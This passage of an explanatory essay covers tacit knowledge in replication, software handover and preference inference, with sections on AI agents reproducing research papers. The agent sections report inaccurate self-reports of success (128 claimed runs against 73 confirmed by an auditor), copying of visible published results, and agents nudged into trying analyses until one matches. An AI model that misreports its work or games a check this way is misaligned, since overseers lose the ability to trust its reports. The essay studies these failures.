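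Researchers from both laboratories had to work together for a long time, preparing tissue side by side, before they found the cause. Enzymes have to break the tissue down into single cells before the cells can be sorted. One laboratory stirred the tissue vigorously while this happened, and the other rocked it gently for much longer. Neither had thought the difference worth reporting. Once both handled the tissue in the same way, their patterns matched.

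Both teams were competent and got consistent results, so neither had any sign from its own work that an instruction was missing. The instruction would have fit in one sentence, but someone had to see the two methods side by side to notice it was missing.

### What cancer papers left out

The breast cell case is well known because the laboratories solved it, so it is weak evidence of how often papers omit such details. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers between 2013 and 2020. After closely reading each paper and its supplements, the team could not write a complete protocol for any of the experiments without asking the original researchers for more information.

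For 17 experiments, the team needed only a few clarifications, such as catalogue numbers or how densely the cells had been growing. For another ten, it rated the clarification it needed as extreme. The paper describing one of these ten left out how many cells the researchers had injected into each mouse and on which days they took the measurements.

Most of these are plain facts that somebody in the original laboratory once knew, so the authors could have filled many of the gaps by email. They were very or extremely helpful for 79 experiments, but gave no help or no reply for 61. One author answered a request for details with "a standard procedure was used", which may have seemed complete to someone who knew that laboratory's standard procedure.

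The number of experiments fell at each stage:

- The team selected 193 experiments from 53 papers.
- It published peer-reviewed plans for 87 experiments from 29 papers.
- It started 76 of them.
- It completed 50, from 23 papers.

Money and paperwork also stopped experiments, so this drop doesn't measure tacit knowledge. In one case the original authors agreed to share a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but the legal agreement was still unfinished after more than a year, so the replication team made its own.

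The laboratory work is better evidence of missing know-how. By that stage the team had detailed protocols that experts had reviewed, often with the original authors' help. Even so, 51 of the 76 experiments needed changes once work began, and the team made all the necessary changes in only 21.

Trial and error rescued some experiments but not others. In one, mice developed cancer as expected, but the team could not detect the tumour cells' glow, which was supposed to show when to start treatment. The team selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find better timing and finished the experiment. In another, at least 80% of the cells had to carry an added gene before the main test could begin. The team tried new cells, new plasmids and suggestions from the original authors, but never reached 80% and stopped as costs rose.

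Errington and colleagues point out that the replication never tested the original claim. It may have failed because the replicators made a mistake, because they lacked a step that nobody had noticed, or because the original procedure never worked as the paper described, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

### How the United States forgot how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The government closed the plant that made it, then decided in 2000 to restart production to refurbish the W76 warhead. According to an official 2009 Los Alamos article, quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, "most personnel involved with the original production process were no longer available". The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge, had to reconstruct the process from historical records and build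 a new facility.

According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, engineers had a tentative process by March 2007, but the material had problems in the final tests. The agency made Fogbank one of its main priorities that September, but this effort also failed. It had a working method a year later, after spending $69 million.

The explanation turned out to be an impurity. Historic Mysteries, a popular history site, recounts that newer cleaning processes had removed the substance that produced it, and that the original makers had not known the impurity was important. The official Los Alamos article is titled *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, but strictly speaking the original makers never had this knowledge, which makes the case a costly example of unrecognized knowledge.

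The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, attributed the loss to poor documentation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes it as saying that the agency "had kept few records of the process". The Center itself emphasises the retirement of experienced staff. Better records and more interviews would probably have saved time, but as with the laser's transformer, nobody knew there was anything to warn about. At best, a full record of where the ingredients came from and how workers cleaned them might have included a clue.

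Lost know-how can also be a convenient argument for replacing old designs. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, says people cited the loss of Fogbank and of skilled staff as a reason to design new warheads instead of refurbishing old ones. The group replies that the agency only needed to put some emphasis on restarting production. This is easier to say after the agency had succeeded, but the success does show that the skill was recoverable.

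### Expert advice that made little difference

Psychologists have directly tested the claim that replications fail because replicators do them badly. In 2015 the large Reproducibility Project: Psychology reported that it could not replicate many published findings. Critics replied that some replicators had ignored expert advice or tested too few people.

*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur, Baranski and colleagues, 2020) picked ten of these replications. The original authors had raised concerns about each design before the replicators collected any data, and only one of the ten had produced a statistically significant result. The new team revised the protocols and had experts review them. Several laboratories then ran both the old and revised versions of each study, with enough participants to detect even fairly small effects.

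The revisions hardly changed the results. Ebersole and colleagues measured effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 in replications with the old protocols and 0.05 in those with the revised protocols. The square of a correlation is the share of variation it accounts for, so the typical effect fell from about 14% of the variation to about a quarter of 1%. If poor protocols had caused the failures, the revised ones should have produced effects much closer to 0.37.

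The choice of studies favoured the critics, because experts had already seen a problem in each case. But the comparison covered only ten studies and tested only advice that experts could put into a protocol. Reviewers would not have told the breast cell laboratories to compare their stirring, because nobody suspected that it mattered. Someone defending one of the ten findings could therefore still suppose that an unnoticed condition made the original study work. But after two versions of the replication and several laboratories, it is reasonable to ask them to name the condition.

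### How "you lacked the skill" protects a false finding

Judging a team's skill by its result, as in the experimenter's regress, can make a chance finding look well supported. Suppose ten teams test an effect that does not exist, and each has a 5% chance of finding it by luck. The chance that at least one team finds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If one team does, and people treat it as skilled and dismiss the other nine as clumsy, every test they consider competent appears to support the finding.

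In a psychology experiment, chance can raise the result as easily as lower it, and journals are more likely to publish the result when it is high. One team's success is therefore weak evidence that the team knew something the others didn't. A high reading in the sapphire measurement was stronger evidence because mistakes nearly always lowered the reading.

Explanations offered only after a failure need similar caution. When Errington and colleagues planned to repeat an experiment on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, they could not get all the original cell lines. Reviewers of the plan accepted other lines from the same disease. After the replication found no statistically significant effect, reviewers blamed the different cells. They also objected to the timing of one experiment, although it matched the original study. They wanted the team to call the result "inconclusive", and the team refused.

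The reviewers may have been right about the cells, but only a new experiment could show it. Publishing the plan in advance at least shows which objections came before the result. It also helps to check the replicators' skill separately from the disputed finding. The requirement that 80% of the cells carry a gene is a check of this kind, since a team can meet it whether or not the original claim is true. In Glasgow, the Russian visitor's predictions about small changes to the apparatus served much the same purpose.

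### AI agents that fill the gaps in papers

AI agents now try to reproduce published research, and their failures are ambiguous in the same way. The agent may have made a mistake, or the paper may have left out something the agent needed.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an early test, removed part of this ambiguity by giving agents clarifications from each paper's authors. The agents had to rebuild the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. The best agent met 21.0% of the requirements, weighted by importance. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in the field reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for the best model tried on them. Because agents received the clarifications, these scores measure engineering more than the ability to work out what a paper omits.

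In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at the omissions. They gave agents the data from 48 social-science papers and a description of the methods, but hid the original code and results, so the agents had to write the analysis themselves. The best agent got the direction of the effect right for 91% of the coefficients it produced, whereas always guessing "positive" would have scored 68%.

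Some of the missing details were very small. One paper did not explain how its data coded political parties, so one agent took 100 to mean the Democrats, while another correctly chose 200. Another paper did not specify which version of a statistical test it used. Many of the largest errors came from units, such as when a paper reported dollars but its data were in cents. The payment team's newcomer made the same kind of mistake with pounds and pence.

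A correct guess counts as much as a correct inference in these scores. When Kohler and colleagues reran two of the agents on 20 papers, the results differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error, a common threshold for a meaningful difference, in 25% to 32% of comparisons between runs. This suggests the agents were filling some gaps arbitrarily, although ordinary coding errors would also make the runs differ.

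Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, examined what such choices can do to a single number. They began with a paper on old stars near the centre of the Milky Way, which reports that the stars spread over about 2.7 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is roughly 3,260 light years). The method left three choices open:

- which of three samples of stars to use;
- whether to leave out part of the sky;
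- whether to correct a known offset in the telescope's measurements of parallax, the tiny shifts in position from which astronomers work out distances.

These choices give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible analyses. All twelve ran without errors and gave answers from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one, which included the parallax correction, came close to the published figure. The paper had stated the size of that correction, and the agents had read it, but they didn't connect it with the later calculation until the twelve results showed how much it mattered.

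The detailed test covers one quantity in one paper. In a wider check of 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*, Wang and colleagues found that 11 did not specify at least one necessary choice. They warn that some of the gaps they list may come from faulty text extraction and still need checking against the original papers.

Agents can also look for missing details outside the paper. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built a system around Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. For relational knowledge, it searches the code of papers that the target paper cites. For collective knowledge, it looks for practices that recur across many similar projects. It treats what the agent learns by running the code and fixing errors as somatic knowledge, though this is quite different from Collins's examples of bodily skill.

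On ten machine-learning tasks, performance differed from that of the official code by an average of only 10.04%. When the researchers removed the trial runs, the gap rose to around 50% in the two fields where they tested this. The habits collected from other projects also helped, which suggests that at least some of a research community's conventions show up in its code. However, the agent could compare each trial with the paper's reported results and keep adjusting, while an agent writing new software usually has no such results to compare against.

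### Judging whether an agent has reproduced a result

An agent that knows the answer can copy it or reach it by the wrong method. Kohler and colleagues found that in early versions of their test, agents often copied the results when they could see them. Two other groups let agents see the published figures but examined the work behind each answer. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 machine-learning papers, and *PAPERBENCHX* (UniPat AI, 2026) covers 93 tasks in fields from antenna design to chemistry.

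| Study | What the agent had to supply | How the researchers judged success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohler and colleagues | Analysis code | Compared each number with the hidden original | Right direction for 91% of coefficients produced |
| Li and colleagues | Code for the method | Compared performance with the official code | Average gap of 10.04% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Anything from a working set-up to all the code | Fixed a target number and had another model audit the logs and outputs | 41% of papers with everything released, 15% without code |
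| *PAPERBENCHX* | A working experiment in specialist software | Ran the agent's work again from scratch and scored the new evidence | 14% of tasks |

The tasks and models differ too much for a ranking. The figure in the last row is low even though the models tested included recent ones, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On 71 of the 93 tasks, no agent achieved a full reproduction. Agents often built and ran much of an experiment but failed to show that its output supported the paper's claim.

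Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so their success rates may understate what the best agents can do, but their account of the failures is still useful. In 63 of 400 runs, the agent wrote the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their allotted computer time, so time was rarely the obstacle. Agents that successfully rebuilt a method first compared a component with a figure in the paper and then ran the full experiment, much like checking the cells before testing the cancer drug.

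The researchers also could not rely on the agents' own reports. The agents reported success in 128 runs, but the auditing model confirmed 73. One agent reported 43 successes when the auditor confirmed 10, and another reported 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

A match can also come from trying analyses until one gives the expected result. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, found that subtle changes to the wording of a request could push agents towards doing this. With the twelve star analyses, such an agent could report only the one that gave 2.7 kiloparsecs. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by specifying all twelve in advance and looking for a match only after every one had run.

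*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, by Abid, describes a public challenge in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from a machine-learning conference. They fully reproduced 266, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242. When a reproduction fails, the paper's author and the person running the agent can again dispute whether the paper was wrong or the agent lacked the skill to reproduce it. The participants kept detailed logs, so someone can compare two attempts and look for the first step at which they differ, much as the breast cell researchers did by working side by side.

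## Apprenticeship and programs handed to new teams

A team that takes over another team's program receives far more than a laser builder got from a published paper. It has the complete, working code and can sometimes question the people who wrote it. Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that even in this case, documents and a working example are not enough to convey the skill, because the main product of programming is an understanding in the programmers' heads.

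### The compiler that a second team extended

Naur, a Danish computer scientist, drew on cases he had seen himself or heard about from people involved. In one, a group he calls A had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular computer, and it worked very well. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly larger version of the same language on a different computer, and decided to start from A's. Under their contract, A supplied personal advice and full documentation, including annotated code and much written discussion of the design.

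Group B worked out how to add the new language features and sent its proposals to Group A for review. In several major cases, B didn't use facilities that were already in the compiler's structure and discussed at length in A's documentation. It instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

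B got its compiler, and other programmers in the same organization later took it over without A's guidance. After about ten years, a member of A found that the original structure was still visible, but that many different kinds of additions had made it useless.

Naur does not describe the structure, so this example is invented. Suppose the online shop's payment program keeps one list of everything that changes what a customer owes, and adds it up to get the balance. A newcomer who has to add gift vouchers stores voucher balances separately and subtracts them at the checkout. The totals are right and every test passes, but the refund code and the sales report read only the list, so both now need special cases for vouchers. The colleague who designed the list would have seen at once that vouchers could be added to it like any other entry.

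Group A had written down the information that Group B needed, and B was keen to succeed. B had trouble because its programmers didn't recognize that the material they had been given applied to the problem they were working on.

Naur calls what they lacked a "theory", a word he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory of something can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the outside world and why it is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, the programmer can also see which existing part the new demand resembles. Naur argues that no document can supply this last ability, because nobody can reduce such resemblances to criteria, just as nobody can do so for resemblances between faces or the tastes of wines.

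Naur concludes that a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He calls rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", and says a new team that tries will probably end up with a different theory that does not quite fit the code. He would rather let the new team throw the old code away and solve the problem afresh.

The evidence is thin. Naur describes a few anonymous cases and has nothing to compare them with. Group B may not have read the long documentation closely, and ten years of hurried changes can ruin a program's structure even when everyone understands it. The Group B case is good evidence for the narrower claim that review by the original programmers caught mistakes their documents had not prevented.

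Naur also goes further than his argument allows when he writes that the theory is "inextricably bound to human beings". At most he has shown that nobody can write the resemblances down as rules. A language model learns resemblances from examples rather than from a list of such rules, so the argument leaves open whether it could learn the ones that matter in a particular program.

### Small tasks and war stories

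Naur thought a newcomer had to work closely with people who already had the theory, doing real tasks under their guidance, the way people learn a musical instrument. The Glasgow physicists learned how to hang a sapphire crystal through much the same kind of training.

Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger gave the standard account of such learning in *Situated Learning* (1991). *Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007) credits them with coining the term "community of practice" for the group that a newcomer joins. They describe newcomers doing real work from the start, beginning with small tasks in which mistakes do little harm. Apprentice tailors in Liberia, for example, first sewed on buttons and hemmed cuffs, then learned to sew the pieces together, and finally learned to cut the cloth. By then they had handled many garments and could see why the pieces were shaped as they were.

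Small tasks do not teach much by themselves. Lave and Wenger also discuss trainee supermarket butchers who wrapped meat where they could not watch the experienced butchers cutting it. A coding agent that fixes minor faults all day is in a similar position if nobody comments on its changes and it never sees how colleagues handle larger faults.

In the 1980s, the anthropologist Julian Orr studied the technicians who repaired photocopiers for Xerox, his own employer, and who learned mainly from one another. According to *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992), the company's official position was that technicians needed only to be able to read and to use hand tools, because the service manual would direct the work. Orr found that they solved difficult faults by talking them through and telling each other "war stories" about earlier repairs.

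Brand explains one of these stories in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*. The copier had parts called dicorotrons, which controlled the electric fields that made the copy. A short circuit in one of them used to burn out a circuit board. Xerox introduced a better board that survived these shorts, but now the machine crashed and displayed the error code E053, which had many possible causes. The manual's list of components to replace for E053 did not include dicorotrons. The storyteller and a colleague spent four hours on the fault. They finally ran the machine long enough for a second code, F066, to appear, and the manual's entry for that code led them to the dicorotrons.

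Anybody could write this knowledge down in a few sentences. Engineers and managers had written the manual, but technicians met the new faults in customers' offices, so the manual lacked it. Collins's term for this is relational knowledge, which is tacit for no deep reason. Brown and Duguid (1991), in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, concluded more generally that people's actual work usually differs fundamentally from how organizations describe it in manuals and training.

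Xerox eventually tested how much of the technicians' knowledge could be written down. Its researchers first built an expert system, a program that diagnosed faults from stored rules, but technicians told them in 1991 that it covered only common faults that everyone could already fix. The researchers then built a database called Eureka, in which technicians recorded tips under "problem", "cause" and "solution" and checked each other's entries. In an early French trial, 40 technicians used Eureka and 40 similar technicians did not. After two months, the users' parts costs and service times were about 10% lower. The training and attention the users received may explain part of the difference, but the result suggests that a useful part of the technicians' knowledge could be written down.

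Cox points out that the database left out details such as the give and take of a conversation, the history of a particular machine and the handling of its owner. Orr and Crowfoot explain that such details matter because listeners use the circumstances in a war story to judge when its facts apply. "For E053, check the dicorotrons" is good advice for a machine with the new board, but on the old board the same short circuit caused a different failure. An agent that retrieves the tip without the circumstances could apply it to the wrong machine.

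The written record can also mislead a reader about how people work. One technician told a researcher that he never wrote notes in his manual because inspectors might take them as signs of non-standard service. He kept his tips on a separate "cheat sheet". An agent that read only the official manuals would find them unmarked and might conclude that technicians followed them.

### Turner's objection to shared hidden rules

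The philosopher Stephen Turner doubts the assumption, implicit so far, that experienced members have something in common that newcomers acquire. In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), he asks whether talk of "shared" practices refers to real things or is only a figure of speech.

Turner argues in *Practice Then and Now* that training can make people's outward performances similar, but does not copy one person's tacit knowledge into another. A learner gets words, examples, objects and corrections, and none of these makes such a copy. Even explicit communication is full of errors, so a hidden channel that produced exact copies would be "little short of magical". Turner is answering the usual argument that colleagues must share hidden rules because they could not work together without them. For that to be true, something would have to put the same rules into each person's head.

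School arithmetic is the main example in Turner (2001), *Throwing Out the Tacit Rule Book*. Some children start by counting on their fingers, while others sing the numbers or learn tables by heart. Teachers correct them all until nearly everyone gives the same answers, which doesn't require every child to learn the same rule. Arithmetic is a special case, though, because it has definite right answers and teachers drill them. People deciding what to wear to the beach get only an occasional disapproving look, and they want different things from the trip. An observer could still write down rules that describe local beachwear, though nobody on the beach would have learned those rules.

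On this view, the members of group A each had their own habits rather than one shared theory. They had formed these habits over years of working on the same code and correcting one another, and the habits led them to object to the same proposals. In *An Interview with Stephen Turner* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner, 2025), Turner calls Lave's work "almost a paradigm case" of what he was criticizing. He also gives more weight than he once did to the public objects that people do share, such as a standard screw thread. A program's code is such an object.

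Gulick (1998), in *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice*, calls Turner's account "needlessly atomistic" because it explains everything by individual habits. That explanation may not be enough for Group A, whose members agreed about proposals that none of them had seen before. It isn't obvious why their separate habits would lead them to agree on a new case. Turner could answer that similar training produces similar reactions to similar cases, which is plausible when the new case is close to the old ones but less so the more it differs from them.

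If Turner is right, a coding agent may not need to recover the original intention. Suppose maintainers reject every change that returns amounts in pounds until the agent reliably returns them in pence. Its work then fits the program, whatever has happened inside the model. Turner's account of human learning draws partly on neural networks, which learn from examples and feedback without being given rules.

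But the agent would need plenty of feedback, and some conventions get much more of it than others. Whether an amount should be in pence or pounds has a right answer, which a test can enforce. Reviewers disagree about how much surrounding code to tidy during a small repair, and they often don't correct it. An agent could practise on a project's past changes and compare its attempts with what maintainers accepted, but it would get no correction on matters the maintainers ignored.

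Matching a colleague's performance on familiar work also doesn't show that an agent can handle unfamiliar cases. If the job that clears the old data runs late for the first time, a colleague who knows why the payment team releases on Tuesdays will wait, but an agent that has learned only the habit will release anyway.

Turner's objection is also about rules that a whole group supposedly shares, so it does not count against intentions that a particular person had. If a programmer capped refunds at £500 because of a fraud in 2023, that reason is an ordinary fact about the past, and an agent that removes the cap may not be corrected until the next fraud.

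### Rebuilding libraries from recovered design documents

In *The Code of Theseus* (October 2026), Sas, Mitrović and colleagues tested how much of a design an agent can get from documents. They had agents rebuild 29 small Python libraries, which are collections of code for other programs to use, without seeing the original code.

Language models, not the original programmers, wrote the documents, using a map of how each library's parts depended on one another and files such as its introductory README. For each library, the models produced a statement of what its users wanted, a list of requirements and a description of how the code divides into parts. Sas and colleagues accept that the original stakeholders' intent "cannot be recovered", so the statement of what users wanted is only a reconstruction that fits the code.

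Every agent received this statement, a list of the names the tests would call, and 30% of the tests. The researchers kept the other 70% for grading. In half the runs, agents also received the requirements and architecture.

To compare structure, they looked at modules, the separate files into which a Python program divides, and left out those that the list of names had already given away. They combined the share of the agent's modules that matched the original (precision, P) with the share of the original's modules that the agent recreated (recall, R):

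F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, if the original has ten such modules and the agent creates eight, six of which match, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67. A perfect match has an F1 of 1.

| Average result | Intent only | With requirements and architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests passed | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| Module match (F1) | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Original modules recreated (recall) | 0.51 | 0.63 |
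| Length of the instructions, in tokens (pieces of words) | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The difference in tests passed was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 5.8. Module match improved significantly, and 17 of the 24 libraries where the measure applied were closer to the original. The extra documents did not significantly change how well the agent's grouping of functions and classes agreed with the original, but that agreement was already high.

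The agent ran on a single model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which may have had trouble with the programming itself, so the low test scores do not show that Naur was right about documents. The agent used up its limit of 1,000 steps in 69% of runs and passed only about half of the tests it could see.

The gain in structure suggests that documents can carry some of a design. Models that had no contact with the programmers wrote these documents, which still brought the rebuilt code closer to the original. Some of the gain could be copying, because the architecture documents name modules and agents tended to build the ones named. Sas and colleagues think copying doesn't explain all of it, since documents that named more modules did not help significantly more.

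Naur could accept all of this. Group B had access to the compiler's whole structure and went wrong when it tried to extend the compiler, but Sas and colleagues did not ask their agents to extend anything. An agent can also recreate a module without knowing why the original programmers kept it separate. And Naur never said that a new team could not write a working program from scratch. He recommended that new teams do this.

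In a closer test, agents would add a feature to an existing library. Some would have only the documents, while others could also question the maintainers. The maintainers would then judge how well each addition fit the library, without knowing which agent had made it. If the agents with only documents did as well as the others, that would be strong evidence against Naur's view.

### What unrecorded reasons cost

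The recovered documents were weakest on qualities such as speed and security. Sas and colleagues suggest this is because the files they used rarely include targets for these qualities. A program may be fast enough without containing any sign of how fast its users needed it to be.

In *The Missing Stop Sign*, the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey calls such gaps "intent debt", which she defines as missing written information about users' goals, assumptions, rejected alternatives and the constraints behind important decisions. The name extends "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey distinguishes intent debt from "cognitive debt", which builds up when people no longer understand their own system. A young company can have little cognitive debt and a lot of intent debt, because everyone knows why the program is the way it is but nobody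 has written it down.

Storey compares this to rural junctions in Ireland that have no stop sign. Local drivers know who goes first, so the missing sign causes no trouble until someone arrives from out of town. A software team used to get a newcomer like this when it hired someone, but now it may get one with every new session of a coding agent.

In *The Intent Debt*, Osmani (2026) makes the same argument about the extra work that unrecorded reasons create. A new colleague picks up reasons over months of conversation and remembers them, but an agent starts most sessions with no memory of earlier ones. An unrecorded reason therefore makes extra work for the team again each time, and for each agent it runs.

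Suppose a note explaining the £500 refund cap would take an hour to write, and working around its absence takes ten minutes each time. If two new programmers a year run into the cap, the note takes three years to save the hour spent writing it. If agents run into it in ten sessions a month, the note saves that hour in under three weeks. This is the calculation that Cowan, David and Foray described, with many more readers.

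The calculation assumes that the agent stops to ask. Osmani thinks it is more likely to make up a plausible reason. His example is a program that waits 300 milliseconds before reacting. Somebody may have chosen the delay for the user's comfort, taken it from a speed test, or typed an arbitrary number. In the last case there is no intention to recover, and it helps the agent to know that it can change the number freely, much as the laser builders needed to know that a banister rail would do.

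Storey and Osmani argue from experience and do not measure the harm. Storey also overstates the problem slightly when she writes that the missing information cannot be recovered from the code "no matter how carefully you inspect it". That is often true of the code, but a reason may survive in a review comment or the edit history. She does not want teams to document everything, and a team that talks constantly may lose little by writing less. But the agent is not part of those conversations, and once the last person who knows a reason has left, nobody can check the agent's guess.

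## Inferring wishes from behaviour and from the state of the world

When nobody recorded or remembers a reason, the results of people's past behaviour may still point to it. AI researchers have studied how a machine could infer what people want from what they do, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning. Most of their examples involve simulated robots, but the reasoning also applies to a program that people have edited for years.

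### A vase that nobody has broken

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door with a vase in the way. Alice forgot to mention the vase, because people rarely think to ask for what they already have, and a robot that follows only her instruction will knock it over. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact. If she didn't mind breaking it, she would probably have done so by now.

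This reasoning follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(intention | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | intention) × P(intention)

The probability of an intention, given some behaviour, is proportional to the intention's prior probability multiplied by how likely the behaviour would be if the person had that intention. The prior is the probability of the intention before anyone looked at the behaviour. Dividing each product by the total for all the candidate intentions makes the probabilities add up to 1.

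To use the formula, the robot needs a model of how people act on their intentions. Researchers usually assume that people choose better actions exponentially more often:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If β is 1, people choose an action worth one point more than the alternative about 2.7 times as often, and one worth three points more about 20 times as often. They choose at random between actions of equal value. The model allows for mistakes but assumes that large ones are rare. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), inferences based on this model can still be correct despite many kinds of error about how people behave, but any such error can invalidate inferences that assume people always act optimally.

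Shah and colleagues' robot works out Alice's wishes in five steps:

1. It describes every situation by a few features, such as the number of broken vases, whether Alice is on a carpet and which door she has reached. A possible set of wishes gives each feature a weight, positive or negative.
2. For one set of weights, it uses the exponential rule to calculate how Alice would probably have moved before the robot arrived.
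3. It adds up the probabilities of all the paths that would have left the room as it is now.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the present room more probable, while taking account of the prior, and repeats this until it finds the best set.
5. It combines these weights with the ones in Alice's instruction and plans a route that scores well on both.

Broken vases get a negative weight, so the robot walks round the vase. Carpets get only a small weight, since the room looks the same whether or not Alice has walked on them. But *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) points out that if a carpet would show footprints and is still pristine, people must have kept off it on purpose.

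A robot that avoided changing anything would also spare the vase, so Shah and colleagues included a harder test with a battery-powered toy train. One of the two spare batteries is gone, and the train is still running. Alice's instruction again mentions only the door. Their robot inferred that she wanted the train to keep running and gave it the last battery. Two rival methods penalise changes to the room, including using up the battery, so robots following them let the train stop.

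The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Its survival was then no evidence of her wishes, and the robot broke it. When the researchers did not tell the robot where Alice had started, it considered that she might have walked past the vase, and so avoided breaking it. This was partly luck, because Alice's real movements did not support the robot's conclusion.

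The longer a vase stays intact in a busy room, the stronger the evidence that people want it whole. But time can weaken evidence about people's goals. Two apples in a basket after a few minutes suggest that Alice is harvesting apples, while only two after a whole day suggest that she isn't very interested. Likewise, old code may be better evidence of what to leave alone than of what people want next.

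These were small grid worlds, and the researchers told the robot exactly how each one worked and which features to consider. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) removed some of this help by having the system learn the features and how to simulate people's actions backwards in time. It could then reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot. A machine still needs some knowledge of how the world works to tell what people have preserved from what would have lasted anyway. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which everybody wants but human effort did not put there.

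### A database index that survived five clean-ups

Suppose the online shop's payment database has an index that looks redundant because another index already covers the same information. An index helps a database find records quickly, but it takes up space and slows down updates. Programmers have cleared out unused parts of the database five times without removing this index. A coding agent now has to carry out the sixth clean-up.

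The numbers here are invented. Most indexes that look redundant are leftovers, so the agent starts with a probability of 0.2 that somebody wants this one. A deliberate index has a 0.95 chance of surviving each clean-up, since programmers occasionally remove things by mistake. A leftover has a 0.6 chance, since they also overlook things. If the five clean-ups were independent, the two explanations compare like this:

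- Deliberate: 0.2 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.155
- Leftover: 0.8 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.062

The probability that the index is deliberate is 0.155 / (0.155 + 0.062), or about 0.71.

But the five clean-ups may all have skipped the file that defines the index for the same reason. For example, a programmer may have decided the first time which files to check, and the others reused the list. The five clean-ups then count as a single observation, and the probability is (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.28. If the list left the file out for a reason unrelated to the index, the survival is not evidence and the probability stays at 0.2, as with the vase that Alice never went near. The edit history may show whether five people looked at the file or one script ran five times.

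What the agent should do also depends on the costs. Suppose that deleting a needed index costs 40 hours of repairs, that keeping a leftover costs two hours in slower updates, and that asking takes an hour and always gets the right answer. The expected costs in hours are then:

| Choice | If the probability is 0.71 | If the probability is 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the index | 28.5 | 11.3 |
| Keep it | 0.6 | 1.4 |
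| Ask | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Keeping the index is the best choice in one case, and asking is the best choice in the other. Deleting it without asking is best only if the agent is more than 97.5% sure that the index is a leftover, because wrongly deleting it would do much more harm than wrongly keeping it.

Asking is less worthwhile when it's possible that nobody knows the answer. At a probability of 0.28, asking is worth the hour only if the chance of getting an answer is at least about 70%. An agent may also not think to ask. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026), language models had to identify a user's hidden goals. None asked a question unprompted, although questions greatly improved the results on some tasks.

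Even at 0.71, the purpose of the index is unknown. It may speed up a month-end report or stop the shop from recording the same payment twice. An agent could keep the index and still defeat its purpose, for instance by rewriting the report so that it no longer uses the index. Removing the index from a test copy of the database would show which operations slow down or fail, but only among those the agent runs.

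### Separating wishes from mistakes

The figure of 0.6 is an assumption about how often programmers overlook something they would want to delete. To estimate it by counting the unwanted indexes that earlier clean-ups missed, the agent would already have to know which indexes people did not want.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together these produce the person's behaviour, π:

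p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, not their wants or the planner that turns those wants into behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, because there is always some planner that would produce that behaviour from those wants. Watching for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

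Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out the explanation. They show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
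- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and always fails.

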